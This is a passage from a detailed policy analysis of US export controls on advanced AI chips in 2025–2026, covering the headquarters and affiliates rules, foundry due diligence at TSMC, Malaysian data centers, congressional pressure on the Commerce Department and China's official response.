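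Even when the parent company at the top is registered in the Cayman Islands, its "headquarters" must mean the place from which people run it. Alibaba's listed parent is registered there but runs its business from Hangzhou. If "headquarters" meant the place of registration, the rule would miss Alibaba and several of China's other large internet companies, which BIS can hardly have intended.

The second buyer is a joint venture owned 70 percent by a Singapore property group and 30 percent by a Beijing cloud company. Its head office is in Singapore, and its ultimate parent is most naturally the property group, so the server maker would not need a license under the headquarters rule. The server maker could be less sure of this if the Beijing company could appoint the chief executive and most of the board, or if the other 70 percent were split among a dozen investment funds, none of which could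 outvote the Beijing company. BIS has not said whether "parent" means the majority owner or the company in control, and it has given no percentage.

Whether a company can have several ultimate parents matters here. In ordinary corporate usage it has only one, the company at the top of the group, whose accounts include it. By that definition, a 30 percent shareholder is not an ultimate parent, and in a 50–50 venture someone has to decide which owner has control. BIS used the plural "ultimate parent companies" once, but this may mean very little, since it was also writing about "entities" in the plural. A seller dealing with a 50–50 venture would be wise to apply for a license or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. For a clear minority stake, that seems excessive unless there are signs that the shareholder has control.

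The server maker must also ask who the racks are for. If the venture is buying them for the Beijing company and will hand them over on arrival, the Beijing company is the real recipient, and its 30 percent stake doesn't matter.

The third buyer started in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Its founders, who are Chinese citizens, set up a Singapore company at the top of the group, and the Beijing company became its subsidiary. If the move is real, the server maker does not need a license. The rule does not mention the nationality of founders or shareholders, or where a company began.

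It is harder to establish whether the move is real. The chief executive and the finance team may work in Singapore while most of the engineers remain in Beijing and perhaps most decisions are still made there. BIS has published no test for weighing these facts. A careful seller would check where senior managers live, where the board meets and who approves large purchases, and keep the evidence. It would also check that the Singapore company no longer has a parent company in Beijing, because a buyer with one would be in the same position as the Hangzhou subsidiary.

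The server maker would still need a license if the Beijing subsidiary ordered the racks in its own name for a site in Malaysia, even though the subsidiary's parent is in Singapore. The rule covers companies headquartered in China as well as companies whose parent is headquartered there.

### The 50 percent ownership rule

Exporters can confuse the headquarters rule with the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025. The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on certain military and sanctions lists, to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that exporters must count indirect holdings and add together the shares of different listed owners. Control without 50 percent ownership does not trigger the rule, but BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors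 as a red flag that calls for further checks.

The Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027.

The two rules would often cover different sales. The headquarters rule covers the Singapore subsidiaries of all Chinese companies, but only for advanced chips and the machines that contain them. The Affiliates Rule would not apply to most Chinese companies' subsidiaries, because the parent companies are not on any US list. It would, however, also cover many ordinary goods, and it would apply to affiliates of listed companies from Dubai or Istanbul.

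If the joint venture's Beijing shareholder were on the Entity List, its 30 percent stake alone would not bring the venture under the Affiliates Rule. If a second listed company bought another 20 percent, their combined 50 percent would. The headquarters rule does not involve adding up ownership stakes. Under the Affiliates Rule, a license applicant must state the ownership percentages and how it determined them, or explain how it tried to find out. BIS has given no comparable instructions about parents and headquarters.

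The suspension therefore gives chip sellers little relief. For now, the restrictions on Apex, a blacklisted Alibaba subsidiary, do not automatically extend to the companies it owns. But sellers still need a license to ship those companies Blackwell servers, because their ultimate parent is Alibaba.

### Chips that arrived without a license

The main danger for a data center that already has the chips is General Prohibition 10 of the EAR. It forbids people to sell, transfer, finance, buy, store, use, lend, transport or service an item if they know or have reason to know that it was exported illegally. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls it a catchall that prohibits virtually all dealings with such goods.

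The May 31 notice increased this danger. Before then, an operator in Johor could say that it had no reason to think its tenant's servers had arrived unlawfully. After BIS said that sales to Chinese companies' overseas units had needed a license all along, an operator that knew its tenant was a Chinese subsidiary had to wonder whether every server delivered in the past year had arrived lawfully.

BIS eased the problem by allowing "bona fide" operators to keep their existing chips running. Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie both read this as suggesting that doing so would not violate General Prohibition 10. They are right to word this cautiously, because BIS did not mention the prohibition, issue a license, or declare the chips lawful. If BIS later accused an operator, the operator would have a strong fair notice defense for what it did while the statement stood, but BIS could withdraw the statement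 at any time.

The permission is also narrower than the prohibition. BIS named only use, storage, disposal and servicing, and left out selling, transferring, buying, lending, financing and transporting. An operator can replace a failed fan in a rack, but it may not be allowed to move the rack to another site or lease it to a new customer. A bank that takes the racks as security for a loan has no clear protection either. It is doubtful that "disposal" includes a sale, because the prohibition lists selling and disposing of goods separately. An operator that wants to do more can report the suspected violation to BIS and ask for permission to deal with the goods, even if another company committed the violation.

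The notice does not define "bona fide operators", and Baker McKenzie note that the term could cover several kinds of business. The owner of the building, the owner of the servers and the company that runs them day to day may be three different firms. "Bona fide" usually means "in good faith", which would exclude a front company that bought servers under a false name. The hardest case is a Chinese subsidiary that bought the servers openly and runs them in its own data center. BIS limited the permission to operators whose activities are "otherwise" consistent with the EAR. If "otherwise" means apart from the unlicensed purchase, the subsidiary is covered. If the purchase counts against the subsidiary, the permission would be of little use to the companies that most obviously need it, so the first reading makes more sense. A cautious subsidiary would still want BIS to confirm it.

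Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule gave data centers already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license.

### Orders and projects since June

Liu reported in early June that trade lawyers and industry insiders expected the guidance to have little practical effect. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries already could not buy advanced chips freely, and Chinese technology firms had turned to data centers in Southeast Asia for computing power. The guidance did not affect their contracts to rent machines.

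Events from June to October seem to support the lawyers' view, although the evidence is thin. No server maker appears to have announced a canceled order or a lost contract because of the guidance. This could be because few such sales had taken place, but sellers that had made them would also have had good reason to keep quiet.

Approved data center investment in Malaysia may have fallen after the guidance, but the figures don't establish that the guidance was the cause. According to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026), the government approved 95.8 billion ringgit ($22.8 billion) of data center and cloud projects in the first half of 2026, nearly 44 percent of all the investment it approved. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, gives a total of 123.5 billion ringgit for the first nine months. If the two figures are comparable, approvals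 came to about 27.7 billion ringgit in the third quarter, the first full quarter after the guidance. That is about 40 percent below the average of the previous two quarters. But a few large projects can greatly change a quarterly total, and the figures include American cloud companies that the guidance did not affect.

The clear signs of trouble date from November and have causes other than the May guidance. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, Teoh (2026) reported on November 13 that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, according to banking executives. The banks were reacting to a smuggling investigation and to the prospect of new American controls, which BIS made public three days later. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) described projects that depend on Chinese demand as especially exposed,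 in an industry that already faced doubts about its financing and returns.

President Trump added to the uncertainty in November when he announced a separate plan to restrict US companies from building data centers overseas. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm quoted by Xinhua, estimates that the plan could affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity. So much happened that month that no one could isolate the effect of the May notice, but the banks' concern about future rules suggests that it was small.

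Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data centers must follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). BIS blacklisted companies in Malaysia the following week, and the government then began preparing an advisory for data centers, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Tan's article also cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. A landlord in that position would have to check who its tenant's customers were to learn that a Chinese company was involved.

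## Could Chinese companies still have their own chips made at TSMC?

The "floodgates" paper also described a gap that BIS did not mention in its May 31 notice. A Chinese company doesn't need Nvidia's chips if it can design its own and pay a foundry (a contract chipmaker) to make them. In January 2025, BIS had issued a rule to stop foundries from unknowingly making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and critics said BIS's non-enforcement policy had disabled that rule too. The critics were largely right about orders from companies outside China that hid their Chinese owners, but much of the rule still worked when the customer was openly Chinese.

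### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei designs the Ascend processors, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a license. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, TSMC nevertheless made Ascend 910B chips for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and the chips ended up with Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

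Hawkins puts the number of processors in the millions. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House panel on China, wrote of "millions" of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. Some AI processors contain more than one die, so the two counts may differ. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

A foundry can make a controlled chip without realizing it, because it knows the die size and manufacturing process but not necessarily how fast the finished chip will run. BIS's foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains that contracts may forbid a foundry from examining the customer's design file, and that the file is a poor guide to performance anyway.

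In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine it with other dies in a more powerful chip.

### What foundries have to prove

BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that a foundry can check. The rule applies to logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, and to chips with "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional kind that those processes generally use. A foundry or a packaging company, which seals dies into finished chips, must presume that any such chip it wants to ship falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. Other sellers do not have to presume this.

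A foundry can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from an "approved" designer showing that the chip is below the performance limits. BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but none from mainland China. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau cannot join the list, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

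"Authorized" designers can also vouch for their own chips. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of partner countries, have no location or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, and agree to give the foundry information for BIS. Designers that met these conditions originally had this status automatically until April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer must also apply for approved status, and its authorization ends 180 days after it applies.

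For all other designers, the presumption could be rebutted only by a certified transistor count. Either a foundry that packages the chip itself outside D:5 and Macau or one of 24 approved packaging companies can certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's text gives no separate figure for 2028. By comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

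Suppose a designer orders a 300-square-millimeter die on a 7-nanometer process that fits about 90 million transistors into each square millimeter. The foundry multiplies area by density and gets 27 billion transistors, so a chip with one such die passes. A chip with two has 54 billion and fails, because the limit applies to the whole package. This method usually overestimates the count, so BIS lets foundries use design software to get a more exact figure in close cases.

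The transistor test did not depend on the designer's nationality. So until November 2026, a Chinese company could have TSMC make a chip on an advanced process without a license, as long as TSMC or an approved packaging company certified that the chip had few enough transistors.

Foundries also have to report to BIS every quarter on the authorized designers they supply, with the products and quantities sold. They attach a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag that it must investigate before going ahead. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025, less than three weeks after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

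### Did the rule still require a license?

If a foundry cannot rebut the presumption, it must comply with "all license requirements applicable to" 3A090.a chips. Saif Khan, who worked on both the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule in the Biden administration, argues that this made the foundry rule depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. The presumption only classifies a chip. The AI Diffusion Rule added the requirement to get a license for chips in that class, wherever they are going, in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). In Khan's view, BIS arguably nullified the foundry rule when it stopped enforcing that requirement.

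McGuire, the former State Department official, warned that front companies for Chinese firms could still order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC (Nellis, 2026, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*).

The official documents support Khan's account of where the license requirement was. As first published, the foundry rule mistakenly left paragraph a chips out of the table of license requirements for 3A090. BIS corrected the table in February 2025 and explained that § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) already contained the requirement.

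But BIS could also have used the correction to argue that its non-enforcement policy covered only obligations that were about to begin in May, and that the foundries' obligation was already in force. Foundries and packaging companies had to comply with the worldwide requirement from January 31, 2025, while other sellers had until May 15. BIS had also written in January that the foundry rule itself "imposes a broader license requirement". This argument would have resembled the one about Chinese subsidiaries.

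BIS does not appear to have made this argument publicly, and its May 31 notice makes it harder to defend, because the notice includes an exception for certain buyers but none for foundries. By April 2026, BIS was also describing the foundry rule as "adding certain presumptions" rather than imposing a license requirement. That description appeared only in a background summary, but it is close to Khan's.

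### How good was BIS's answer?

A BIS official told Hawkins that the foundry gap did not exist and that the bureau had not rescinded any part of the rule. The bureau had not rescinded any of it, but Khan had not said that it had. BIS predicted that the extra time from the April extension would produce about 20 more approved designers, which shows that it expected companies to keep using the system, but not that it would penalize a foundry for shipping without a license to a customer in a place such as Singapore.

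BIS's better argument was that supplying a Chinese front company remained illegal whatever happened to the worldwide requirement. Whether this prohibition was enough depends on what the foundry knows about its customer. Suppose that in June 2026 TSMC received an order for the 54-billion-transistor chip from a designer that was neither approved nor authorized.

If the designer was in Shanghai and wanted the chips delivered there, TSMC needed a license. It had to treat the chips as 3A090.a, and BIS had never stopped requiring licenses to ship those to China. Khan's argument does not change this, so an exact repeat of the Sophgo order, with delivery to China, would still have needed a license.

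If the customer was openly a Singapore subsidiary of the Shanghai company, TSMC needed a license under the headquarters rule, because the May 31 notice applied to foundries as well as server makers.

A sale to a Singapore company that hid its Chinese owner was just as illegal, but TSMC had no way of knowing that. The buyer appeared to be a local company in a country where BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for local buyers, so TSMC could have shipped the chips without counting the transistors or asking BIS. The foundry rule was supposed to prevent this by making TSMC either prove that the chip was harmless or apply for a license before shipping, which is much better than a penalty after Huawei has the chips.

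Hogan Lovells reads the rules as imposing strict liability, which would mean TSMC could be fined even if a customer deceived it. After the Huawei case, that risk still gave TSMC good reason to keep checking its customers.

Chinese companies probably were still having AI chips made at TSMC. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, reports that before the November rule, TSMC could check the technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs to determine whether they fell outside US controls. One source said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process, although Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The known evidence suggests that these companies relied on the foundry rule's own exemptions rather than the gap that Khan and McGuire described. There is no public evidence that a front company used that gap.

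### The guidance that did not appear

In early June, the BIS official told Hawkins that the bureau was considering further guidance on the foundry rule. Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked for a direct answer on June 8. BIS published an FAQ on June 17 about whether the May notice covered servers, but it did not give that answer.

However, the file's original name began with "fdd-faqs", and FDD is the usual abbreviation for the foundry due diligence rule. BIS later changed the name to "May-31-FAQ" without explanation, as Senator Warren pointed out in a letter to Kessler published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The original name alone is weak evidence, since someone could have chosen it by mistake. But on June 23, Politico Pro ran a story headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". Together with the official's remark to Hawkins, this makes it likely that BIS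 drafted guidance on foundries and then decided not to publish it.

At a July 14 House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the BIS budget, Kessler testified that a chipmaker would violate US controls if it provided advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. According to Warren's letter, he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement meant to prevent such orders.

Either answer would have been awkward. If Kessler had said yes, BIS would have been holding foundries to a requirement it had publicly dropped, even for customers in countries such as Japan and Germany as well as Singapore. If he had said no, he would have conceded much of Khan's argument. His testimony did not resolve the uncertainty foundries had faced since May. They knew that selling to a front company was illegal, but not whether they needed a license for an unfamiliar customer that appeared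 genuine.

In an August letter, Moolenaar still considered it unclear whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to "non-approved designers located outside of China" without the rule's checks. The administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the effect of that announcement on foundries was disputed. Tom's Hardware, which quoted the letter, mistakenly wrote that the administration had announced it would not enforce the foundry rule.

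### What changed in November 2026

BIS changed both the presumption and the license requirements behind it on November 19. 이 (2026) explains in the South Korean Electronic Times article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a foundry can no longer use transistor counts to rebut the presumption for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The foundry can now rebut it only if the designer is approved or authorized.

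Chinese companies cannot get either status. TSMC therefore needs a license for any chip it makes for them at 16 nanometers or below, unless a license exception applies. This closes the gap that Khan described, but it also ends the lawful production of smaller chips for Chinese designers. It affects other companies too. 이 reports that small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor test, and that South Korea's foundry and packaging industry expects to suffer. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

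The Straits Times reports that TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometers and below unless customers obtained US licenses. Chinese designers will generally have to use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips use 7-nanometer or more advanced processes. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

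The new rule only partly supplies the license requirement that Khan said was missing. BIS formally rescinded the worldwide requirement, which removed Khan's "legal hook". It now relies on the headquarters rule and on license requirements for particular destinations. Morrison Foerster lists those destinations as groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five added countries.

This solves the problem of the front company in Singapore, because TSMC must treat the company's chip as 3A090.a and get a license to send it there, even if TSMC never discovers the Chinese owner.

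The result would apparently be different if the same people set up the company in Taiwan and took delivery there. Taiwan is not a restricted destination, so TSMC would need a license only under the headquarters rule, and the company would be hiding the fact that makes that rule apply. Until December 31, 2026, the company could also pose as an authorized designer and certify its own chip, though TSMC would then have to vet the company and report it to BIS.

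BIS has restored the license requirement only where it thinks diversion is most likely, though it can add countries later. For now, customers elsewhere depend less on government approval than on TSMC's own checks, which cover parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. TSMC's instructions extend these checks to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, Japan, Europe, the United States and Southeast Asia.

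## What did Congress do?

Members of Congress began demanding explanations from the Commerce Department the day after the May 31 notice. By early December 2026 they had sent a series of letters and secured a date for the commerce secretary to testify, but Congress had passed no law on the subject. Most of the pressure that got results came in November, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed led many Republicans to get involved.

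### The first week of June

The first statement came on June 1 from Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Warren is the committee's top Democrat, and Kim is the top Democrat on its subcommittee for national security and trade. They wrote in *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure* that the administration's failure to update its rules "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced chips to reach companies headquartered in China. They called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent*.

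The two senators also said that Commerce could close the loophole "today" by issuing clear and comprehensive guidance, even though BIS had issued guidance the day before. They may have meant the foundry gap, or found the one-page notice inadequate. By July, Warren was treating the two gaps separately and accepted that the notice had closed the gap for finished chips.

A week later, on June 8, Republican Jim Banks of Indiana joined Kim in asking BIS to directly address the custom chip orders that Chinese companies' overseas units place with foundries. They wrote that controls with such a gap "offer no meaningful protection" to national security or American industry. BIS did not immediately respond to Nellis about the letter either, but it tightened the foundry rule five months later.

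### Warren's demand for BIS's records

On July 23, Warren released a July 17 letter to Kessler that went further than the earlier requests because it relied on a legal right to information. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to hand over "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations if the chairman or ranking minority member of a responsible committee asks for it.

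This is an unusual power for a member of the minority. The majority normally decides whether a committee issues a subpoena, so a ranking member can write to a department but cannot compel it to answer. Export records are also harder to get than most government records, because the same act exempts license applications and related documents from the Freedom of Information Act. The provision Warren used gives the responsible committees access to them, but members may not publish anything a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national interest.

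In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren made six demands and set a deadline of August 7. The first demand was the most important for the dispute over past sales. Warren asked for every advisory opinion, is-informed letter or other written communication since May 13, 2025, in which BIS told a company whether it needed a license to ship advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered buyers. That would include the disputed advisory opinion from spring 2026, if it exists. The other demands concerned foundries and covered BIS's letters to them, their license applications, quarterly reports and vetting forms, and every draft of the June 17 FAQ.

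The statutory wording fits some of these demands better than others. Foundries sent BIS the quarterly reports, so BIS clearly "obtained" them. BIS wrote the advisory opinions and the FAQ drafts itself, and could argue that the provision does not cover its own writing. Warren could answer that, under the same part of the act, the confidentiality rules do not authorize withholding information from Congress. She probably has the better argument about advisory opinions, since BIS can hardly write one without information from the company that requested it, but her case for the internal drafts is weaker.

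The right is harder to enforce, because the provision contains no penalty for a department that ignores a request and courts have not settled whether members of Congress can sue when that happens. In 2020 a federal appeals court let House members pursue a similar claim, under a different law, for records about President Trump's hotel lease in Washington. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, but the members dropped their case, and the justices then vacated the ruling, so it no longer serves as binding precedent.

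It is unclear whether BIS met the August deadline, and the public might not know if it had, because the committee is limited in what it can publish. Warren will soon have other ways to press for the records. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) notes that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a majority can vote to issue subpoenas.

### BIS's staff, licenses and blacklist

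Warren wrote again on July 29, this time to both Lutnick and Kessler, about how they were running BIS. In April, before the May notice, Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) had already described licensing bottlenecks, departing staff and a lack of policy direction at BIS, even as its workload grew.

The letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives these figures:

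| | Recent | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to process a license application | 62 days (2025) | 38 days (2023) |
| License applications processed in a year | 30,500 (2025) | about 38,000 (average for 2019–2023) |
| Additions to the Entity List | none from October 9, 2025, to late July 2026 | 465 in 2023 |

The letter gives the middle row's earlier figure only indirectly, by describing 30,500 as a 20 percent decrease.

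The first row is the best evidence of a slowdown. An average of 62 days is still within the 90 days the regulations allow for deciding an application or referring it to the president. But such an average normally includes only finished cases, so it would leave out the applications that Warren said BIS was holding indefinitely. Warren also cited reports that Kessler was contributing to the delays by stalling applications so that he could go through large numbers of documents.

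The fall in the number of applications processed is harder to interpret because companies may have submitted fewer. Warren asked BIS how many it had received. The figure also comes from BIS's report for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, nearly four months before Trump took office.

Citing a GAO report, Warren said the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its employees. That figure is for the whole department, not BIS specifically. She asked separately how many people had left BIS since January 20, 2025, and how many of them it had replaced.

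Warren's letter contradicts itself about the Entity List. She wrote that BIS had added no one since October 2025, but also asked why it had made only four additions in 2026. She had probably confused additions with BIS's four Federal Register notices that year, a number she called the lowest in 24 years. Her broader point that BIS was adding few companies has better support, because Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on blacklisting more than 100 firms that officials considered security risks.

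These delays matter for the May guidance because a seller unsure whether a customer counts as Chinese may have to ask BIS, and the customer may not wait two months or more for the answer. The November 2026 rule probably added to the workload because it required licenses for most buyers in five more countries. The backlog mostly hurts sellers whose customers BIS would eventually approve, and makes little difference to Chinese subsidiaries that BIS would refuse anyway.

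Warren asked for answers by August 12. At his confirmation in 2025, Kessler had promised Congress "strong enforcement to deter noncompliance". By the time BIS blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed in November, members of both parties were asking why the agency had taken so long.

### Lutnick's delayed testimony

Lutnick had not testified to the Banking Committee about the chip sales by December 5, six months after Warren and Kim asked him to. He eventually agreed to appear because of Megaspeed.

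According to Mollman, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and took part in an inspection there in June 2025, but BIS did not blacklist the company for another 17 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State and Defense had urged Commerce for months to act. The case became a national scandal in November.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. On November 19, Democratic Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick whether Nvidia had received confidential information about the investigation and whether Kessler had let the company contact the investigators. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand and that he told the investigators to continue "strictly by the book" when he learned of it. This is the department's most specific public defense of BIS's management, but it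 covers only one investigation, not the staffing or the license delays.

Lutnick agreed to testify on December 10, then withdrew. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to appear, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The White House said the same day that Lutnick would accept a new date, which became December 17. On December 3, the committee voted with no audible opposition to let Scott subpoena Lutnick if he failed to appear. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, describe the scandal as one of the few issues on which congressional Republicans had broadly defied Trump.

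Senators could also use the hearing to ask about the disputed year. Kim said on December 3 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified behind closed doors that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out. Kim also said Teter had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but did not specify which drafts. If Teter did share them, the companies that stood to gain from a gap in the rules may have known more about BIS's plans than most exporters did.

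Scott also ordered Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer to preserve documents for the Megaspeed investigation. The order may also protect some of the sales records that would show how many chips Chinese companies' overseas units bought.

### Where the parties agreed and differed

Both parties wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying the best American chips through foreign units. Banks signed the foundry letter with Kim. Moolenaar, also a Republican, raised the same problem in August. No prominent member of either party seems to have argued for allowing such sales without a license.

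The parties differed at first over whom to blame. In June, Democrats Warren and Kim accused Lutnick of "reckless mismanagement", while Republicans Banks and Moolenaar asked for better rules. Warren also tied BIS's choices to the president's business interests. In the July 29 letter, she objected to BIS giving G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced chips without a license after Emirati investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. Republicans did not make that accusation in their letters about the chip gap.

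Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that in November many Republicans were signaling support for tighter controls, and some, like Scott, were openly criticizing a Republican cabinet secretary.

### The bills

Congress's best chance of turning this agreement into law was the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The chip measures had broader support. Leaders of both chambers agreed to add three of them to the final text, and on December 3 Scott gave the last approval the measures needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). He had not signaled support for them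 before (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Neither chamber had voted on the final text by December 5.

The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Senator Banks, is the measure most relevant to Chinese companies' overseas units. Banks got it into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. A provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick targets Chinese AI companies that use chips remotely in foreign data centers.

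The ban's reach depends on how the final text defines the buyer. A ban on shipments to China alone would miss overseas units, as the October 2022 controls did. If the text also covers companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, it would put much of the headquarters rule into statute for the strongest chips. BIS then couldn't approve those sales or drop the requirement by rewriting its regulations. Officials could still decline to enforce the law, as the Trump administration did in 2025 with the statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

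The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where advanced chips go after they leave the United States. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods: inspections of data centers, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

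Location tracking would help against smuggling. If a dealer sold a rack to a Malaysian bank and it was then moved to Shanghai, its signal could reveal the move. But tracking would not flag a rack that a Chinese subsidiary bought for its own data center in Johor, because the rack would still be in Johor. Inspections and company statements could identify such cases only if they also recorded who owned the machines.

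The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It does not deal with overseas units. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get US permission.

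In January 2026, the House passed a separate bill on chip rental, the Remote Access Security Act. It would give BIS clear authority to control access to listed chips over a network, including access by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but it would not affect the subsidiary's purchases. It is not one of the three measures that Faisal lists for the defense bill, although McCormick's language partly overlaps with it.

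Other proposals would mainly give the government more information. In June, Moolenaar and the Democratic representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspicious customers to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). In August, Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a package of four bills. According to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), one of them would require an annual assessment of China's chips, data centers and computing capacity, and of its attempts to evade US controls. If the assessment also counted Chinese-owned chips in other countries, it would provide a figure that neither BIS nor Congress has published.

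In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar earlier measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill. At the December 3 hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and asked Huang why he now supported it. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks attributed to him.

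## How did Beijing and Chinese companies respond?

China's Ministry of Commerce criticized the May 31 notice four days after BIS published it, but did not announce or threaten any countermeasure. The ministry reacted much more sharply to the November 2026 rule. Chinese companies appear to have said almost nothing in public about the notice, and there is little evidence that it changed what they did.

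### The ministry's statement of June 4

Commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian, answering a reporter's question at a regular press conference in Beijing, said that the United States had for years abused export controls in the name of national security, harming Chinese companies, disrupting trade and damaging the stability of the global chip supply chain. China urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" and halt discriminatory measures. *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"* (Huang and Xie, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the answer at length.

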